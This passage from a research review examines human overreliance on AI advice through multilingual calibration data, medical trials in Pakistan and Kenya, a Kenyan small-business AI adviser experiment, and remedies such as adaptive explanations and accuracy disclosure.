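The mismatch depended on the kind of question. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence each fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence by only 3.3. A person who asks for facts in a language the model handles less well is therefore more exposed to overconfident answers than one who asks for help with a logic puzzle.

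The averages also don't show how much the models differ. Many developers build on the same few underlying models. The eight products based on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A company that relied on English rankings could easily choose one of the eight without knowing that it was much less accurate in Tamil.

These figures probably understate the problem, because a language model had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. Du and colleagues tested this by giving the models human and AI translations of the same items. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% in the AI translations and 94.1% in the human ones. AI translations may stay closer to the English original, which makes them easier for a model but less like what a person would write. This could also inflate scores on other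 multilingual tests.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises studies from 2022 and 2024 that also found worse calibration outside English, particularly in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. However, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found only small changes in the calibration of GPT-5.4, a more capable model, when researchers translated tasks into an underrepresented language. Worse calibration outside English may therefore be mainly a problem of weaker models, as the gap in accuracy between languages is.

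*Beyond Calibration* also reports that models were more confident on average when they fabricated an answer than when they made other kinds of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence in fabricated answers was 0.84 before they reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards. Good calibration on average does not help much with a particular invented fact if the model is especially confident when it fabricates.

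### What an uncritical user takes on

Du and colleagues' results can be used to calculate how many extra errors a user accepts by switching languages. Suppose a service shows an answer only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off, which its developers set so that 95% of the answers shown in English are right. Suppose also that they use the same cut-off for every language and that the user accepts every answer shown.

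| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 50 |
| Indonesian | 93.4% | 66 |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 76 |
| Hindi | 91.3% | 87 |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 94 |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 100 |

In every row, the user accepts all the wrong answers, so the rate of overreliance is 100%. But someone who uses the service in Swahili accepts almost twice as many wrong answers as someone who uses it in English, and a Tamil user accepts exactly twice as many. To end up with only 50 errors, the Swahili user would have to catch 44 of the 94 wrong answers, while the English user would not need to catch any.

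The example can be extended to compare the effect of language with that of trust. The number of errors a user takes on is

errors accepted = wrong answers shown × share of wrong answers accepted

Language changes how often a model is wrong, and trust may change how often users accept its wrong answers. Suppose one user accepts 50% of the wrong answers and a somewhat more trusting user accepts 55%. Going by the warm-chatbot experiment, a rise in trust of 0.3 standard deviations might produce about that difference.

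| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 shown | Accepts 50% | Accepts 55% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 27.5 |
| Swahili | 47 | 51.7 |

With these models, switching from English to Swahili adds 22 errors, while the extra trust adds only 2.5 errors in English. A survey that found equal trust among English and Swahili speakers would not show most of the difference in their risk.

With a model as strong as Fable 5.2, the effects of language and user trust are about the same size. If the model is right 94% of the time in English, it gives 60 wrong answers per 1,000 and, based on Anthropic's figures, about 68 in Swahili. A user who accepts half of the wrong answers accepts 30 in English and 34 in Swahili, while the more trusting user accepts 33 in English.

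Whether trust in AI is justified in the high-trust countries depends on who is using it there and in what language. Most of the Indian and Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne survey had degrees, and many of them probably use chatbots in English, where their trust is more likely to be justified. A Nigerian farmer who gets advice in Hausa from a small model on a cheap phone may accept far more errors, even if he trusts AI less than they do.

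## Doctors in Pakistan and clinics in Kenya

Two medical studies in lower-income countries recorded what health workers did with advice from GPT-4o. In Pakistan, researchers planted errors in the advice to see whether doctors would catch them. In Kenya, a chain of clinics used the model to check clinicians' work with real patients, and most of its advice was good. Both studies measure behaviour where a mistake can be serious, though neither compares countries.

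### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice alongside their usual reference sources. About 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

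Half of the doctors received error-free advice on all six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors on three of them. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. An earlier registration, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participants earned a point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and further points for listing findings that supported or contradicted them, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. A doctor who chose the wrong disease could therefore still earn a fair number of points.

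| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores average all six cases, including the three on which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was twice as large as the average loss, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Without the statistical adjustment, the losses would be 23 and 29 points.

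Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors in the trial immune to wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Harm done and help missed

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap could have two causes. Wrong advice may have led doctors away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, and those doctors also lacked the help that the other group received.

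Suppose doctors score 85% on a case with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75% without advice, the wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points, and the other 10 points of the gap are what right advice would have added. If they would have scored 57% without advice, the wrong advice did no harm. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because it had no group assigned to work without AI advice.

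Other trials give mixed evidence on how much correct advice helps. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. If correct advice also helped little in Pakistan, most of the 28-point loss would be harm from wrong advice. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a Spanish study, cites recent work suggesting that the benefits may be larger when doctors have had AI training, as the Pakistani doctors had. Some of the loss was therefore probably the missed benefit of correct advice.

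The doctors who received flawed advice also had no reason to expect errors in half of the cases. Someone who has usually found a chatbot right may reasonably check it less often, and will then do badly when a researcher puts errors in half of its answers.

### A comparison with radiologists

A German-led experiment by Dratsch and colleagues offers a rough comparison with a rich country. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

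| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The Pakistani trial's 14-point loss is much smaller than any of these partly because it includes cases with correct advice. On the cases with wrong advice alone, the estimated loss for the top diagnosis is 29 to 37 points, which is similar to the very experienced radiologists' loss and smaller than the others'.

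Even these figures are not really comparable. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, whereas some of the Pakistani doctors never consulted the chatbot. Choosing a category for an image is also very different from working through a written case with reference books available. But the comparison gives no reason to think doctors in Pakistan are easier to mislead than doctors in a rich country.

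### When AI Consult interrupts

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice, and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, which runs 16 affordable clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works:

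1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's electronic record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on from that part, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
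4. Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.
5. After a red warning, the clinician can change the plan or leave it alone. A change triggers another check.

Much of the design work went into timing. Penda first considered checking records only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained their plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early version didn't show a green tick when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

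Penda also chose to keep the tool silent about some real shortcomings in clinicians' work. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, but Penda relaxed the rules for incomplete medical histories because they produced too many pop-ups. Clinicians may start ignoring the tool if it interrupts them too often.

Clinicians write down their own decision before they see the model's feedback, much as participants do in a two-step experiment. This makes it harder to copy the AI's answer without thinking. But they could still rely too much on the absence of a warning. The table shows how often reviewing doctors found an error, grouped by the last colour the tool showed for that part of the visit.

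| | Last colour red | Last colour yellow | Last colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Error in diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Error in treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A clinician who took a green tick as proof that the treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time. In one such case, the tool did not suggest a safer alternative to a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The colour was not a useful guide to whether the clinician had chosen the right tests. Reviewers also found no treatment error in about a third of the cases where a clinician left a red warning in place.

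### The effect on diagnosis and treatment

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran invisibly and recorded the warnings it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

To measure errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They rated the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on separate five-point scales, and Korom and colleagues counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The results below cover the main study period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

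| | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

If these ratings are right, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Even with the tool, half of the visits had a treatment error.

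The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, so the low agreement is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study), so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care. That would fit the large effect on patient histories, but it fits less well with the reviewers' finding that clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicine less often.

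The extra checking also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

### Ignored warnings and active rollout

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning still in place. In the first weeks, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were clearing hardly any more of them than clinicians who could not. During this first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, too little to rule out chance.

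Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, judged most of them good and tried to persuade clinicians to act on them. Experienced colleagues coached the clinicians at each clinic and discussed real cases where a warning had improved care. Managers showed each clinician how often they left red warnings in place and how they ranked against their colleagues, and praised those who did well.

The share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The drop can't all be credited to the coaching, because Penda had also fixed slow responses and red warnings that were not always visible. Some clinicians did not change, and the tenth who left the most warnings in place began leaving more again towards the end.

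The 20% is a share of all visits, including those without a warning, so clinicians ignored a larger share of the warnings. By the end of the study, about 35% of visits had a red result on the tool's first check of at least one part of the record. If no other visits ended in red, clinicians left a warning in place in more than half of these. In the other group the share was 80–90%, which suggests that some warnings disappear anyway as clinicians complete the record. This calculation is rough because a warning can first appear late in a visit.

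Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer warnings over time. The share of their visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that satisfied the tool.

The clinicians often ignored AI Consult, although all 36 who answered a survey said that it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The 21 who did not answer may have been less keen, but the responses still show that clinicians can view a tool favourably without relying on it.

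Pushing clinicians to clear red warnings carries a risk, because the measure gives the same credit for accepting a bad warning as for accepting a good one. It would work well as long as nearly all the warnings were right, but it could increase overreliance if the model got worse or Penda used it for unfamiliar conditions.

### OpenAI's part and the later trial

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the reviewers. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded reviewers limit how far these interests could have shaped the results, but an independent test of whether patients benefited was clearly desirable.

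The study found little sign of that. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes at the 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

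Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other.

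Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimated a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%.

The comparison group may also have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians working without the tool had probably been using it the week before. If they had learned better habits from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

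Fourteen days is a short time to see the benefit of detecting some conditions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult led a clinical officer in Nairobi to examine an infant more carefully and hear a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. An infant with an undetected heart defect might well seem fine two weeks later, so the trial would not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

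The Gates Foundation funded this trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. But the trial was not fully independent of the companies involved. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two authors held stock options in Penda, and that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed the tool.

### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 individual red warnings. It judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232.

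The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included every neutral or unsafe warning, 634 involved good advice. The main problem was therefore underreliance. The figures would be quite different if half the warnings had been wrong, as half the advice was in the Pakistani trial's flawed-advice group.

An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), gives a more worrying picture of the rare cases in which the AI was wrong. It examined the first version of AI Consult, which ran only when clinicians pressed a button. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Some of the mistakes occurred because the model failed to account for local conditions. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level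 of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), which is about the closest these studies come to a rate of overreliance in real clinics. They acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for a patient.

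Inertia may partly explain the gap between 58% and 22%, which suggests that clinicians were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the advice with major safety concerns, much of it endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes or left something out, so a clinician who changed nothing could count as following it. Helpful advice usually required a change of plan, but in 62% of visits clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI.

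In absolute numbers, good advice still had more influence than bad. It removed or reduced a risk to the patient in 118 visits, while clinicians adopted harmful advice in 67.

### What wrong advice costs a useful tool

The Pakistani trial estimates how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice. The Kenyan studies estimate the net effect of a tool whose advice is mostly right. The two are connected:

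net effect = gain from right advice − (share of advice that is wrong × gap between right and wrong advice)

Both the net effect and the gain are measured against working without AI. Suppose right advice raises a doctor's score by 5 points and the gap is 28 points, as estimated from the Pakistani trial.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 4% | +3.9 points |
| 18% | 0 points |
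| 50% | −9 points |

In the Kenyan trial, about 4% of the red warnings were unsafe or inappropriate, while in Pakistan, half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was wrong. The same doctors could therefore be badly misled in an experiment and still do better with a tool like Penda's. However, the 5-point gain is invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful.

The gap may also change as a tool improves. People who have seen a tool give right answers for months may stop checking it, so each remaining error could do more damage than the planted errors did in Pakistan. But clinicians using the current AI Consult write down their own decision before a warning appears, which could make a wrong warning less persuasive than a chatbot's ready-made diagnosis.

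## AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

Doctors in the medical studies could judge whether advice was right. Business advice is harder to judge because a price cut that rescues one shop may ruin another. Otis, Clarke and colleagues therefore measured how an AI adviser affected revenue and profit in a field experiment in Kenya, published in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They found no clear average benefit. Businesses that were already doing well may have gained over 15%, while weaker ones did nearly 10% worse.

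### The assistant and the comparison group

The researchers recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Many sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the average monthly profit was about 19,500 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120). More than half had finished college, and 36% already used ChatGPT every week, so they were not typical of Kenya's small traders.

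Half of the owners got free WhatsApp access to an assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It was instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on one. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

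The other half got links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. This group made a useful comparison because hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, so they were unlikely to change the group's results. Since both groups had been offered help, neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its results to please the researchers.

Owners completed three surveys before the assistant became available in 2023 and four over about two months afterwards. In each survey, they reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined these four figures into one index. About 97% of owners completed every survey.

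### Effects on strong and weak businesses

The table gives the estimates from a revision by Otis and colleagues (2024). "Weak" businesses were below the median on the index before the experiment, and "strong" ones were above it.

| | Effect of access to the assistant, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weak businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
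| Strong businesses | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Strong minus weak | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The evidence that the assistant harmed weak businesses is firmer than the evidence that it helped strong ones, because the interval for strong businesses includes zero. The published version has the same pattern, with p-values of 0.02 for weak businesses and 0.09 for strong ones after correction for multiple tests.

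Otis and colleagues registered their plan in August 2023, before the follow-up surveys, and named only three characteristics to test: earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. This makes it less likely than usual that a difference between subgroups arose by chance. Only earlier performance made a clear difference. Businesses recovering from unusually bad months can't explain this result, because that would have happened equally in the comparison group.

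Still, the size of the gap is uncertain. It shrank from 0.27 standard deviations in a 2024 preprint of *The Uneven Impact* to nearly 0.25 in another preprint and just over 0.20 in the published version. The results were also weaker on a logarithm-like scale that the researchers had included in their plan. They reasonably argue that this scale gives far too much weight to owners who report earning nothing, but they chose which scale to emphasise after registering both.

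### Questions, advice and choices

Low-performing owners might have done worse because they asked different questions, received worse advice, or chose worse from similar suggestions. The published appendix shows few differences in the questions they asked or the advice they received. This comparison covers the owners who used the assistant at least once, nearly nine in ten of those with access.

| | Weak businesses | Strong businesses |
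|---|---|---|
| Messages sent, average | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Messages sent, median | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received, average | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Suggestions received, median | 15 | 15 |
| Words per answer | 168 | 166 |

Owners of weak and strong businesses also asked about similar topics. In the 2024 revision, the researchers trained software to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than the 52% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the assistant's answers.

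In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues had originally argued instead that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. For example, one owner wrote that low demand was bankrupting a shop, while another asked how best to spend 20,000 shillings on expansion. The evidence was thin. Weak owners' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on a measure of difficulty, but the confidence interval included zero.

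The published version attributes the unequal results to which advice owners chose to follow. The latest data favour this explanation but don't rule out the earlier one. The software's accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 58%, so it might have missed a modest difference. Also, an owner whose business is growing and one whose business is close to failure can ask how to attract customers in much the same words.

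### What the owners did with the advice

The evidence about choices comes from surveys in which owners described recent changes to their businesses. Strong owners with the assistant were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention AI than those without it. Among weak owners, the difference was only about 2 points, which could be chance. Strong owners with the assistant also used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which the researchers take as a sign of more specific changes.

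*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of changes that strong business owners made. The owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Weak owners more often cut prices or spent money on advertising.

In one conversation in the appendix, a milk seller with a weak business asked what else to stock and chose the AI assistant's suggestion of other dairy products. Customers disliked them, and the seller later reported that yoghurt had failed. The assistant then suggested cheese, ice cream and custard.

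The owner of a thriving fast-food stall objected that unusual dishes would raise prices beyond what customers could pay. The owner added that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not reflect what regulars wanted. After trying one special meal with fair results, the owner asked whether to change the whole menu, and the assistant recommended adding dishes one at a time. The stall owner clearly knew things that the assistant did not, though two conversations are weak evidence.

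The claim that discounts and advertising caused the losses is tentative because it relies on a search of owners' descriptions for words such as "discount", "free", "offer" and "advertising". The figures for owners with the assistant are approximate because they are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Share mentioning discounts or advertising | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
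|---|---|---|
| Weak businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Strong businesses | 55% | 50% |

Without the assistant, strong owners mentioned these tactics more often than weak owners did. The assistant mainly raised weak owners to about the level of strong ones, so the tactics can't be harmful in general. They might still have been wrong for these businesses, but nobody measured the profit or loss from each change. The word search was also crude, since an owner who wrote about "offering after sales service" would have counted as discounting or advertising.

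The same advice can suit one shop and harm another. In a hypothetical example, two shops each sell 100 items at 100 shillings. Both cut the price by 10%, and each then sells 130 items.

| | Cost per item | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer | 80 shillings | 2,000 shillings | 1,300 shillings |
| Hairdresser selling home-made oil | 40 shillings | 6,000 shillings | 6,500 shillings |

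The grocer would need to sell 200 items to match the old profit, while the hairdresser would need only 120. Without the costs, an assistant can't determine which case applies. Either shop would also lose revenue if its sales rose by less than about 11%.

### Selecting advice and relying on it

Nobody graded whether each suggestion was right for the business, so the experiment cannot measure the rate of overreliance. It does allow a rough comparison of how much advice the two groups followed. Owners were more likely to use a word when describing changes if it had appeared in the assistant's answers. The increase was 2.6 percentage points for weak owners and 3.4 points for strong ones, after adjusting for the words in the owner's own questions.

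If anything, the owners who gained relied on the assistant slightly more. Their advantage would come from relying on it appropriately, by picking the suggestions that suited their business. Judging risk by how often people act on AI advice would have wrongly put these owners at higher risk than the other group.

Differences in national trust can't explain the result, because every owner in the study lived in Kenya. It is also unclear whether Kenya is a high-trust country, since the Melbourne survey did not include it and other polls of Kenyans give conflicting results. Weak owners may have trusted the assistant more and questioned it less, but Otis and colleagues did not ask owners how much they trusted it.

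Skill in selecting advice is the most natural explanation, but it is an inference from business results. The researchers randomised access to the assistant but not the owners' skill, and strong businesses differ from weak ones in other ways, such as earning more, which makes a new product line easier to afford. The owner of a weak business might recognise the best suggestion but lack the money for it and offer a discount instead. Training in evaluating advice would do little for that owner, but a small loan might help.

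Low-performing owners may also have lost money without choosing especially bad advice. The experiment compares them with similar owners who followed their own ideas, so even an ordinary suggestion would do harm if it replaced a better plan. For example, a trader who spends a month organising a loyalty scheme has less time to find a cheaper supplier.

### An early model and later evidence

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and current models would probably give owners fewer poor suggestions to filter out. But a better model may not solve the whole problem, because owners' questions averaged about 14 words, which is rarely enough to describe a shop's costs, competitors and savings. A model that asked about these first, or had access to the shop's accounts, might give much better advice than one that guessed.

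The assistant's design may matter as much as the model. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, compares the assistant to a brainstorming engine, which is most useful to people who can already tell good ideas from bad. He reports that Otis had forthcoming work on a similar population using a differently designed mentor, with "quite different" results. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap in expertise.

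Experiments from 2026 in other settings give mixed results. Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. The model raised average performance, but some participants gained a lot while others gained little or did worse. By contrast, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* that AI narrowed the gap in task performance between more and less educated people.

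*Verified, not generated* (2026) tries to reconcile such findings by proposing that AI tends to help weaker users most when it supplies expertise they lack or does a task it is reliably good at. In one study, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Where AI has widened gaps or done harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept from it. The Kenyan result fits this explanation, although the explanation was partly based on that result.

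Two months is also a short time for a business. Over a longer period, weak owners might have learned to ignore bad suggestions, or strong owners might have lost interest. Nordqvist (2026), in *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded*, describes another randomised study in Kenya, in which business lessons sent by text message improved knowledge and management at first. A year after the launch, the measured effects had disappeared.

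The ILO has since built its own WhatsApp adviser, SABY, from the same family of training materials that the comparison group received. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* that 838 entrepreneurs, mostly in Kenya, had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it by July 2026, but notes that such figures don't show whether anyone's profits rose. In the earlier experiment, message counts would have been misleading, because the owners who lost money sent slightly more messages than those who appeared to gain.

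## Ways to reduce overreliance, and whether they should vary by country

In the Kenyan business experiment, the owners who seem to have gained from the AI adviser followed slightly more of its advice than those who lost money, so a remedy that made everyone follow less advice could have hurt the owners who were gaining. Most remedies for overreliance carry this risk, because a warning that puts people off wrong answers tends to put them off some right ones too.

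How much underreliance is worth accepting depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

largest acceptable rise in underreliance = fall in overreliance × (share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (harm from accepting a wrong answer ÷ harm from rejecting a right one)

The table applies this to an invented warning that lowers overreliance by 10 percentage points.

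| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Acceptable rise in underreliance if both mistakes do equal harm | Acceptable rise if accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 100 points |
| 80% | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 5.3 points |

If a model is right 95% of the time, a warning that makes users reject even 1% of its correct answers does more harm than good on everyday questions. The same warning could be well worth having for questions about drug doses. As models improve, remedies for overreliance need to become more selective.

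### Support that adapts to the user's trust

One selective approach is to intervene only when a person's trust is very high or very low. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on British and American participants, including doctors who diagnosed written cases. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

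Those ratings concerned one assistant that the doctors had just used. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance. National surveys mostly measure something closer to that general tendency.

Each participant worked through 30 questions. The method repeats the same steps for each one:

1. The user answers alone.
2. The assistant gives its own answer, with a percentage for how confident it is.
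3. If the user's last trust rating was 4 or less out of 10, the assistant adds three or four sentences in support of its answer. If the rating was above 8, it adds one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In between, it adds nothing.
4. The user gives a final answer.
5. The user learns the right answer and rates their trust in the assistant again.

Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In the last experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with help from a small Llama model, and half of them got the adaptive version. The results below cover only questions where the person and the model initially disagreed.

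| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers that were right, when trust was above 8 or below 5 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gain in accuracy suggests that people did not simply swap one kind of mistake for the other. Timing also seems to matter, because accuracy fell when every doctor saw supporting explanations on every case. When people always saw reasons for doubt from an overconfident assistant, those with high trust did worse than with no explanation. A plain ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. Users had to wait 15 seconds after seeing a supporting explanation, so some of its benefit may have come from the wait.

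Real services would struggle to copy this method. Participants learned after every question whether the AI was right, which rarely happens to someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. They also rated their trust 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, for example from the AI's recent accuracy, but their estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51 at best). On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, no estimate scored above 0.50 at spotting moments of high or low trust.

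The method would be even harder to use across countries, because people differ in how they use rating scales. If Indians gave higher ratings than Finns with the same attitude, Indians would see more counter-arguments under a fixed threshold for no good reason. Comparing each person's rating with their own average would reduce this problem.

### Disclosing how accurate the system is

Telling people how often an AI is right doesn't require knowing how much they trust it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. About half of the participants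 were told this number before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
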